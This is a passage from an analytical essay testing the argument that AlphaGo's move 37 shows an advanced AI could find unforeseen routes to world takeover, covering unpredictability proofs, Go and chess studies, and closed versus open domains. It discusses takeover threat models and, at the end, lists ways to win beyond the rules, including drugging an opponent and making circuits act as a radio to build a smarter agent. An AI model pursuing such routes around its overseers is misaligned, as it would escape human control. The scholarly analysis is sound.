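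A process can reach a predictable result by an unpredictable path without being intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a pinball machine. The ball's path is hard to predict, but it ends up at the bottom because the table slopes. In the Stockfish case, the result is predictable because of the engine's skill, so confidence in the result can be no greater than confidence in that skill.

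### What stands in for a track record

The 99 per cent in the worked example came from the assumption about the engine. If the engine found the winning move only half the time, the observer would still give each move a probability of 10 per cent, but the chance of a win would fall to 50 per cent. The example also assumed that a winning move existed. If the observer thought that only 60 per cent likely, the chance of a win would be about 59 per cent, even if the engine found such moves 99 per cent of the time.

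In chess, a long record of games supports both assumptions. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur player's essay, gives Stockfish 14 a rating of 3,549 and puts the author's chance of beating it at 1 in 1.3 million. In chess's Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so this estimate implies a gap of about 2,450 points. Nobody has to play 1.3 million games to calculate it, because amateurs lose to club players, club players to masters and masters to engines, and those results connect the two ends of the scale. The author thinks the true chance is lower still, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

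Nothing comparable exists for attempts to take over the world. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a case with no formal record. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you are confident that you will arrive. Yudkowsky says this confidence requires you to believe that the friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city.

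To judge whether an AI attempting a takeover meets these three conditions, one would need evidence about each. The strong conclusion assumes the goal. Tests on other tasks can show how well the AI plans, but they are weaker evidence the more a takeover differs from those tasks. It is hardest to find an equivalent for the driver's knowledge of the city, which a resident gains by driving its roads and finding out which ones are blocked. An AI would need similar knowledge of how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to an attempt that nobody has made before. It might have good evidence about parts of this, but its skill at Go doesn't show that it does.

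Supporters of the takeover argument sometimes cite history in place of the missing record. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the argument that people of the 10th century could not have contained those of the 20th, although both groups were human. Like the Aztecs' encounter with guns, this suggests that undiscovered strategies exist. But it compares two whole civilisations separated by a thousand years of discoveries, whereas a new AI would face the civilisation that built it and start with much the same science.

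### Must a smarter agent be unpredictable?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. In an argument that Arbital names after Vinge, anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves, and its programmers gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did.

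Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals.

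The proof shows only that people will fail to predict some of an agent's decisions. A chess master might predict 39 of an engine's 40 moves and lose because of the other one. Even a novice can predict an engine's move with certainty when it has only one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and says that his result limits how well such predictions can work. The proof does not establish how many decisions people would miss, or whether those would be the important ones.

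It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a program's decisions must be as smart as the program. Someone who runs an exact copy of it under the same conditions can predict its output without any skill. In a sense they can now make the same decisions, but only by using the program. Yampolskiy cites the principle that some complex programs cannot be predicted without running them, which still allows people to predict them by running them. This works well for a board game, where the copy can face exactly the same position. It would work less well for an AI acting in the world, because people cannot copy the world along with the program.

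Unpredictability does not imply intelligence either. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. A random player breaks this rule, since it is less intelligent than its opponent but harder to predict than most people. So does a perfect tic-tac-toe program, which an adult can predict as well as anyone could. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI less competent than people can still be unpredictable if it searches a part of the search space that people find difficult. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms may describe cases like this.

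People who cannot predict an agent's exact move may still be able to predict something more useful, such as its purpose or its type. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they knew its goal. Arbital adds that people can sometimes predict the type of action without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables moved electrical energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require energy, so we may be able to recognise that an agent is collecting it without knowing the agent's plan.

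We can also predict some limits on what an agent can do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks we could still use the laws of physics to rule out some futures with powerful AI. Another passage Yampolskiy quotes gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which no amount of intelligence should make possible. Such limits are only as reliable as our knowledge of the laws behind them, and they leave many futures possible. But they apply to every plan the agent might choose, so we can use them without guessing the plan.

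Yampolskiy's proof does not support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. We know that a chess program that controls only its moves will not start a war, even though we cannot predict those moves. Establishing something similar about everything a more capable AI could do would be far harder, and perhaps impossible. But the difficulty would come from the number and variety of its options, not from our inability to predict which one it will take.

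### The comparison with share prices

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a fuller version of Yudkowsky's comparison between AlphaGo's moves and share prices. An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict. The share prices of large American companies are roughly efficient in this sense, since hardly anyone can reliably predict a change of 10 per cent over the next month.

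The Arbital article distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy is always at least as good for its goals as the best one you can think of. Share prices are an example of epistemic efficiency only, because a price is an estimate and does not choose a strategy. The takeover argument depends on something closer to instrumental efficiency. The article acknowledges that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains.

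Even chess engines meet the standard only for some observers. In 2016 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that even the smartest human could see a flaw in an engine's play unaided. The Arbital article is more cautious, and says that modern engines are not so strong that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. It recommends treating an engine as efficient relative to an ordinary person, but not to a grandmaster with hours to think. AlphaGo did not meet the standard during the match. After it lost game 4, Yudkowsky wrote that it was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that a few of its stupid-looking moves really were stupid. Anyone who had applied the share-price rule strictly would have mistaken those moves for good ones.

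The comparison works best where something keeps removing errors. If a share is obviously too cheap, traders can profit by buying it, and their purchases push the price up until the error is gone. AlphaGo's training also removed errors over millions of games, because versions that made exploitable mistakes lost. Where nobody can profit from correcting an error, it may last for years. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had long recognised. Those investors had no way to make money by fixing the mistake themselves. A takeover plan would be more like the company's strategy than its share price, unless the AI could test the plan repeatedly and learn from the failures.

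But an AI might be dangerous without being efficient. A commenter on the Arbital article says that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes better than people in every way. The investors' case shows how an AI could be dangerous even if people can see its mistakes, since they recognised the company's mistake for years and still could not make it stop.

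## How far beyond human understanding the moves were

The surprise premise is about winning moves that the best humans had not foreseen. Experts clearly did not foresee move 37, but it is less clear that the move was a winning one. It is also less clear that such moves stay beyond human understanding, because players have since spent ten years studying with programs stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee.

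### Later analyses of move 37

AI Sensei found that KataGo would also have played move 37 after one exchange. In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who is not an expert player reports that KataGo rates the move as very good but not the best. The commenter also reports that the move did not change either side's chances of winning and that Lee's reply was the best available.

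KataGo's main developer, an expert-strength amateur and a better-qualified commenter in the same discussion, agrees that the evaluation changes little over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. But the developer calls Lee's reply only "fine" and thinks both players had other options that were about equally good.

The developer also reports that a recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games, reportedly gave it 1 in 10,000. So the move was strange by human standards, but a program that didn't learn from human games doesn't have to search long to find it.

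According to the developer, nobody could find such a move by calculation alone, because the position contains no critical tactics to solve. The likely continuations are obvious, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that they would be.

These verdicts are only moderately firm because they all come from versions of one engine, whose evaluations are estimates, and the LessWrong comments give no winning chances or search times. But they agree that the move was sound and didn't decide the game. People at DeepMind have described it in grander terms. Hassabis writes of "a single creative play" that showed AI's potential (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026), and a research team that includes him calls it "exceptionally strong". The engine analyses support "creative" better than "exceptionally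 strong". If AlphaGo had other moves about as good, it would probably have had much the same chance of winning without move 37.

AlphaGo's advantage over Lee therefore more likely came from many small gains. The developer says that today's engines often suggest moves professionals might not consider that are "ever so slightly better on average". Engines are weaker at long, sharp sequences that need exact calculation, where top professionals still occasionally outplay them.

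### What Go professionals learned

If the machines' moves were beyond human understanding, professionals should have gained little from studying them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo choose its own move in every position. A human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the two moves' chances of winning. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance and the human's gives 49, the human move scores 97.

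Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database, and called that move novel. Over the decades, novel moves had tended to come later in the game, because more sequences were already on record. After the programs appeared, players began to make novel moves earlier.

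Their novel moves also improved more than their other moves. The table, calculated from the study's regression, shows average quality in percentage points relative to familiar moves before the programs appeared, adjusted for the player and the move number.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the programs appeared, professionals who left the known sequences usually weakened their position. Afterwards, this penalty almost disappeared. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move could add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who made no errors.

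Memorising the engines' moves cannot explain the whole improvement in human play. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when the researchers removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games no longer follow any known sequence by move 21. It rose, too, in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

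The study leaves open whether the programs caused the improvement, but other research suggests that they did. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on AI and elite performance, describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality stayed level until a free engine appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

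One weakness of Shin and colleagues' study is that it uses KataGo to score moves, and KataGo is one of the programs that professionals learn from. If KataGo evaluates some kind of position wrongly, a player who picks up the same error will seem to have improved. KataGo is so much stronger than people that this probably doesn't explain much of the result, but the scores measure agreement with an engine as well as skill.

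People may also have been moving towards the machines' style before the machines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of human games, which found that players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often as time went on. The match rate rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017.

AI is still far stronger at Go than any human. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A gap of 1,285 points implies odds of about 1,600 to 1 against the human. Professionals now study AI's moves, but even top players don't understand all of them, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by towforce (2026), a user of a computer-chess forum. One top player told the magazine that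 AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero, and new ones

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated whether AlphaZero's neural network had developed the chess concepts that people use, although it had never seen a human game. They took concepts that programmers had already turned into formulas, such as whether a player has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept's value from a weighted sum of the numbers inside one layer of the network. If a probe predicts well on positions it has not seen, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

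The positions came from 100,000 human games, and the team tested each probe on up to 30,000 positions that had not been used to train it. The probes could at least partly reconstruct many human concepts. Most of these concepts were hard to find until about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, after which the probes' accuracy rose quickly. AlphaZero also learned in an order that would be familiar to a chess teacher. According to a 2021 preprint of the study, its evaluations depended mainly on material (the value of the pieces on the board) early in training, and factors such as king safety and mobility became important much later.

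AlphaZero's knowledge only partly matches human concepts, and for some concepts the match weakened as it got stronger. Late in training, the probes became worse at predicting Stockfish's scores for material and threats. Probes can also detect only the concepts researchers test for, and they cannot show that the network uses those concepts to choose moves. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with ours, but it does not measure how much of that knowledge falls outside human concepts.

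Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for that remainder. They give move 37 as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a line that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ be the list of numbers inside one layer of the network at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ the list at the same step of the rejected line. They look for a list of weights *v* that satisfies

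*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step *t*

Among the lists that satisfied this condition, the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which set most weights to zero. The resulting list represents something that AlphaZero plays for in the preferred line and gives up in the rejected one. The researchers kept a candidate only if another AI played the relevant positions better after learning from examples of it and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

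In one example, White has a strong attack on Black's exposed king. Most players would continue it by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, even though this takes a long time and relieves the pressure on the king. The researchers say only this plan keeps White's advantage. They find the concept behind it hard to put into words without oversimplifying, and describe it roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

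They then tried to teach such concepts to four top grandmasters. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the share of puzzles in which each player found AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
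| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. The experiment had no untaught group for comparison, so practice or chance may explain part of the improvement. A more important limitation is that the researchers had discarded any concepts that another AI could not learn from examples. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some machine-only ideas, but it provides little evidence about what share of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn.

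### Whether chess is too cramped a test

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a more reassuring reading of AlphaZero's chess in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They write that the program found no secret shortcuts to victory and rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. In their view, its incomprehensible moves are rare, and many of them make sense once an expert has played out a few variations. The expert can then explain why a move is among the best candidates, even if not why it beats the next best one.

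They add that human chess changed little. Players learned to push the h-pawn (the pawn nearest the edge on the king's side) somewhat more often and became less afraid to give up pawns to restrict an opponent. The accuracy of play in world championship games did not jump suddenly in the 2000s or 2010s. They infer from this that a superhuman AI asked to design a fusion power plant would work much as human engineers do, only faster and more efficiently.

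Part of the evidence for rediscovery is weaker than it looks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, tracks how often the program used certain openings during training. But DeepMind chose the openings that were most common in human games, so this tracking could not reveal openings that people had never tried. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero at first tried different openings from those that people first favoured, and played a greater variety of moves.

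One commenter on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that makes a version of the argument, replied that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas and that Go would be a better test. Another commenter noted that Go programs play different openings from those of 2015. One is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals used to think this was a bad move so early in the game, but now they play it too. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

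Yudkowsky replied with his familiar argument that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated, poorly understood domains. He places chess much closer to tic-tac-toe than to a war in which present-day Russia easily defeats all of 11th-century Earth. Another commenter objected that intelligence might reach diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain, and that Russia would win because of its industry and weapons. It is much less obvious that 200 people with only modern knowledge could conquer the 11th century.

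Go does seem to have held more surprises than chess, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. But chess players had been studying with strong engines for about two decades when AlphaZero appeared, and those engines had caused surprises too. Kasparov was so astonished by Deep Blue's play in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM of cheating. AlphaZero's chess may have looked familiar partly because earlier machines had already changed how people played. Go professionals had no such preparation in 2016, so Go is the better test of a first encounter with a superhuman player. It is also a less reassuring one, although Ke's statement exaggerates. KataGo's developer thinks the new openings matter less to human players than having a program point out their mistakes.

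### Whether anyone could explain the move

The LessWrong discussion began when someone who had never played Go asked whether anyone could explain move 37 to them. They were willing to study for up to eight hours and pay up to about $100. Ideally, they would then be able to look at similar boards and say where such a move would be good and why. They wanted to know whether people could require AI systems to explain their strategies without giving up much performance. Most strategies that AI has found seemed understandable to them, and move 37 was the closest to a counterexample they knew of.

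KataGo's developer thinks nobody could practically put the reasons for the move into words, because it depends on an intuition about which positions are preferable. An explanation would probably satisfy the listener's curiosity without giving the real reason. Professionals who have the right intuition today mostly acquired it by practising with engines and playing against others who had done the same. Another commenter agreed that a novice would have to play a lot. The developer also doubts that the move was different in kind from surprising human moves, since top professionals intuitively find moves that strong amateurs would never consider.

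If that is right, a rule that AI systems must explain their plans in words would have forbidden a sound and harmless move. It might also encourage systems to make up plausible explanations. Forbidding move 37 alone would have hardly weakened AlphaGo's position, because other moves were about equally good. But small losses add up over a game, so a program that had to follow the rule on every move would probably lose to one that didn't. Competing companies or countries would feel the same pressure to drop the rule.

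Someone checking an AI's plan, however, may only need to know whether it would do serious harm, which can be easier to establish than why it is the best plan. But if the plan has effects in the world, the checker, like the commentators in Seoul, might be able to follow each step without being able to judge where the steps lead. A requirement to explain plans also won't help against a system that acts without submitting its plan to anyone.

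### Understanding that comes after the game

The later analyses support calling move 37 surprising and unpredictable for the people watching in 2016, but only partly uncontainable. Players could see the move and its likely continuations, and had only dismissed the kind of position it led to. Top professionals still cannot explain some other engine moves, which may be better examples of strong uncontainability.

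None of the later learning helped Lee. Ke had a year to study AlphaGo's games against Lee and still lost every game, though to a stronger version. The large improvement in professional play came only after players had their own engine and could use it to analyze any position as often as they liked. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which also studied Go players after AlphaGo, found that human decisions seem to improve when people can observe an AI's reasoning. People facing a takeover attempt could prepare this way only if they could study the system, or one much like it, before it acted.

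## The objection that a game's search space is fixed and fully specified

The transfer premise is that the real world also holds winning moves that nobody has foreseen, and that an advanced AI could find them. The main objection is that AlphaGo found its moves in a closed domain, where people had settled the options, the rules and the goal before the game began, which nobody has done for an attempt to take over the world.

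Commentators raised this objection as soon as AlphaGo started beating professionals. In *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser wrote that real-world rules are often not rigid and that unexpected events keep upsetting people's plans. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* adds that people constantly change how they measure success and even the purpose of what they do. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* uses this point to argue directly against the idea of a takeover.

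The objection is hard to assess in this general form. It becomes stronger if we list what Go supplied and ask what AlphaGo's method would have lost without each item.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo did not have to come up with its own options, because the policy network gives a probability to every legal move and the tree search compares only the moves on that list. If an option is missing from the list, the search can't reach it however long it runs. Move 37, at P10, had a very low probability, so the search took longer to reach it, but it was on the list from the start. A program planning a political campaign would have to generate its own list of options and could not check that the list was complete.

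Both players in Go can also see the whole position. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that in such games a player only has to think forward from the current situation. Without a full view, the search would have to start from many possible positions and find a move that did well across them. Programs can still win games with hidden information. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of Texas hold'em, in which players can't see their opponents' cards. But those cards all come from a known deck of 52, whereas a general has no complete list of what an enemy might be hiding.

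The rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move, and AlphaGo applied them at every step of every simulation. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, the roboticist Stein (2018) contrasts this with a robot looking for someone's office in a building it has never seen. The robot has no rule for working out what is behind the next door. A program can instead learn a model of its surroundings, as DeepMind's MuZero learned from practice how each game behaves. According to Fortune (2020), MuZero did very well at the video game Ms. Pac-Man even when it had time to explore only six or seven possible moves. But it could practise each game as often as it needed to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a perfect model and a learned estimate are hugely different, especially when reality is complex.

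Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and DeepMind trained the value network to predict which. Without a clear result, the network would have had nothing to predict. A poorly chosen substitute for a clear result can do harm. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay's goal was to engage people, and it learned that racist insults did this best. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. A takeover has a result of sorts, since the AI either ends up in control or doesn't, but the AI would learn that result only at the end and would need some other measure of progress until then.

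AlphaGo had a single opponent, who could win only if it lost. The program could therefore use its own evaluation of positions to predict Lee's replies, assuming he would choose whatever was worst for AlphaGo. In politics the same person may be a rival on one issue and an ally on another, so a program would need a separate estimate of what each person wants.

Finally, AlphaGo could play as many practice games as its makers had computing time for, under the same rules as the match. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that such self-play forces a program to keep improving, because whenever it discovers something, its opponent immediately uses it in return. Chelsea Finn, who was using AI to control robot arms, pointed out that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her simulations could teach an arm basic physics but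 not the details of touching a surface, so the arm needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap.

AlphaGo needed this practice because tens of thousands of human games, all played under identical rules, were not enough to train the value network. There have been far fewer coups and wars, and no two had the same rules.

The table compares Go with three activities that a takeover might involve.

| What Go supplies | Persuasion | Politics | War |
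|---|---|---|---|
| Every legal option | No | Only for formal procedures, such as votes | No |
| The full state | No, beliefs are hidden | No | No, each side hides its forces |
| Exact consequences | No | No | Only for physical details, such as a shell's flight |
| An unambiguous score | Sometimes, such as a purchase | Partly: seats are countable, influence is not | Partly: surrender is clear, but a victory can cost more than it gains |
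| One opponent with opposite interests | Rarely | No | Sometimes, though both sides usually want to avoid some outcomes |
| Free, perfect simulation | No, but real trials can be cheap | No | No, war games are only approximate |

Persuasion comes closest to Go in the number of real trials it allows, because a program can talk to millions of people. The recommendation algorithms that Harari describes learned from users on a similar scale. War doesn't allow comparable practice, because the same war can't be repeated.

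Ivan and Indurkhya (2019), in *On modelling the emergence of logical thinking*, argue that people had formalised tasks such as Go in ways that made it "easy" for automated methods to beat them. If so, move 37 is evidence of what a program can find once people have formalised a task, but much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has formalised. This doesn't rule out an AI finding surprising strategies by another method, or doing some of the formalising itself.

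### Small worlds and stable worlds

Domingos doubted that the ideas behind AlphaZero would generalise easily, and told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing". The technology writer George Gilder (2020), in *Can a Machine Really Write for the New Yorker?*, similarly calls Go "entirely a map or symbol system" with no territory. A Go stone doesn't stand for anything beyond itself, whereas an army's map may show a bridge that has since washed away. Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* quotes Gilder's argument in his book *Gaming AI* that such errors add up relentlessly in real-world uses. Mind Matters also credits the book with the remark that in games like chess and Go the map is the territory.

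Gilder's own use of the argument is a reason for caution about it. He applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which handled words without contact with the things they describe. He called its output gibberish and expected OpenAI to decline into a pursuit for "dilettantes". Later language models write coherent prose and working software, so a program can evidently learn a good deal about the world from what people have written about it. He also admits that neither he nor other critics of AI predicted the victory at Go.

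Decision theory offers a more exact way to draw the line. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) treats a decision as a choice among acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. In his example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. There are three acts (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away) and two states (good or rotten), so he has six consequences to compare.

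In principle, a person could list every act and state for the rest of their life in the same way and settle on one plan today. Savage associates this idea with the proverb "Look before you leap" and says that taking it to the extreme would be "utterly ridiculous". In practice, people confine their attention to a small world, a problem simple enough for them to look before they leap. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a large world as having "some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them".

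Go is not clearly a small world in Savage's sense, since he mentions chess alongside planning a picnic as something that people cannot do by considering every possibility in advance. Chess and Go have complete rules but too many possible games to work through. A picnic has the further problem that nobody can list everything that might happen at it. AlphaGo dealt with the size of Go by estimating what it could not calculate, but it never had to deal with an incomplete list of possibilities. Savage could not find general rules for choosing which small world to consider, and thought that it might be a matter of judgement and experience. AlphaGo did not face that choice, because the rules of Go define every possible position and move.

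In *Psychological AI* (2023), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, such as chess and Go. He calls this the stable-world principle. His contrasting case is Google Flu Trends, which used people's internet searches to estimate how many doctor visits were due to flu. Google's engineers analysed 50 million search queries and chose 45 variables, using data from 2003 to 2007, when flu came mostly in winter. When swine flu arrived in spring 2009, the program underestimated visits for months. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, after which the program overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks.

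A rule that repeated the latest week's figure would have done better, with an average error of 9 per cent between 2007 and 2015, compared with 20 per cent for the program. This is good evidence that more data and complexity may not help when conditions change, but it doesn't show that simple rules are always better then. In a later comparison that Gigerenzer reports, no model beat the simple rule at one to two weeks, but a neural network was best at three to four.

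Landgrebe and Smith take the objection furthest in *Why machines do not understand* (2023). They hold that a computer can only partly emulate a complex system such as a human being, just as a weather forecast only partly emulates the weather. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, concludes that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

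*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument as a claim about the models available to science, not the speed of computers. One difficulty is that complex systems have no stable phase space, meaning no fixed set of possible states. Go has a fixed set of about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, whereas societies keep acquiring new currencies, parties and weapons, so a model built today has no variable for some of what will matter later. Another is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, such as repeated throws of a die, one long run gives reliable averages for later runs, but a country's past doesn't give reliable averages for its future.

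William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. Their argument also does not rule out a takeover, because a partial understanding can be enough to seize power. Napoleon did so without a mathematical model of France. An AI would not need to emulate its opponents completely, only to understand the situation better than they did.

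### A theorem about games with shared interests

In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), the economist Mehmet Ismail proves a different kind of impossibility result, about two-player games in which both players always see the whole position, including games where both can gain. He counts an AI as superhuman across these games if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it, and experts never judge its strategy to be below the human average. One player outperforms another by having a higher expected payoff over repeated games in which they swap roles.

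The theorem says that no such AI can exist if the human has all of these advantages:

- Access: the human can read the AI's program and so knows its strategy.
- Rationality: the human chooses the best reply to that strategy.
- Freedom of the mind: the AI cannot copy the human's brain and so cannot always predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the total prize grows each time someone continues. In a ten-turn example, whoever stops on turn *t* gets *t* + 1 dollars, and the other player gets *t* − 1. Stopping on turn 1 pays $2 and $0, while stopping on turn 10 pays $11 and $9. If nobody stops, the first player gets $12 and the second gets $10.

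On turn 10 the second player does better by stopping, with $11 instead of $10. The first player can foresee this and so does better by stopping on turn 9, and the same reasoning leads back to turn 1. An AI that followed this reasoning would stop at once and collect $2. But experiments have repeatedly found that people playing long versions of this game continue well beyond the first turn and earn more, so experts would judge the AI's strategy below average. If the AI plans to stop on turn 7 instead, a human who has read its program will stop on turn 6 and get $7 while the AI gets $5, so the human outperforms it over repeated games.

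King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) summarises the result as four assumptions, only three of which can hold at once: the three advantages and the existence of a superhuman AI. An AI may therefore outperform a human who cannot read its program, replies badly or is predictable. At least one of these might well be true of people facing a takeover attempt.

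The theorem has little bearing on takeover for other reasons too. An AI doesn't have to be unbeatable at every game to take over, and in the example it still earned $5, more than it would have by stopping at once. The games in the proof also have complete rules, so they are as closed as Go.

The centipede game is more useful for showing what self-play can miss. Two copies of a program that keep looking for the best reply to each other may stop on turn 1, even though the program could earn more by continuing with a willing human. Go players have nothing to gain by cooperating, so self-play doesn't have this problem in Go. Ismail (2024) argues in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* that an AI should count as general only if it is also superhuman in games where winning isn't clearly defined. Most dealings between governments or companies are like this, and we can learn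 little from AlphaGo's record about how well an AI would bargain or recruit allies.

### Exploring a space and changing it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between kinds of creativity bears on the same question. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she describes exploratory creativity as finding new ideas within a conceptual space, or structured way of thinking. These ideas may be unexpected, but one can see immediately that they obey the space's rules. Transformational creativity changes one or more dimensions of the space, making possible ideas that could not have arisen before. In *Computer models of creativity*, she also discusses combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as poets often do.

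Exploration can lead a long way even when the rules stay fixed. In *The types of creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives the example of groups, collections of symmetries that obey four simple axioms. Without changing those axioms, mathematicians spent 150 years classifying the finite simple groups. The work culminated in the discovery of the Monster, a group with more symmetries than the Earth has atoms.

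Du Sautoy also calls move 37 exploratory, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37*. This seems right, because P10 was always a legal move and AlphaGo didn't change the rules of Go. It supports the objection, since it means the move is no evidence that a machine can go outside the search space people gave it. But du Sautoy also reports Boden's estimate that exploration accounts for 97 per cent of human creativity. If that is even roughly right, an AI that could only explore could still do most of what creative people do.

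Whether an idea counts as exploratory also depends on where we draw the boundary of the space. Bribing the referee is outside the rules of chess, so a player who thinks only about chess would have to change the space to reach it, but it is a familiar option to someone thinking about people and money.

### Winning at chess away from the board

Yudkowsky replies that the real world is more dangerous than a game because it is more open. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with a chess game between two people in a physical room. One player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, or annoy them until they made a mistake. The player could also bribe the opponent with candy, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while they looked away, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seemed to have cheated. A more exotic option is to make some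 badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto the internet and build a smarter agent there to arrange the victory. The last option listed is to achieve the purpose of winning in an entirely different way.

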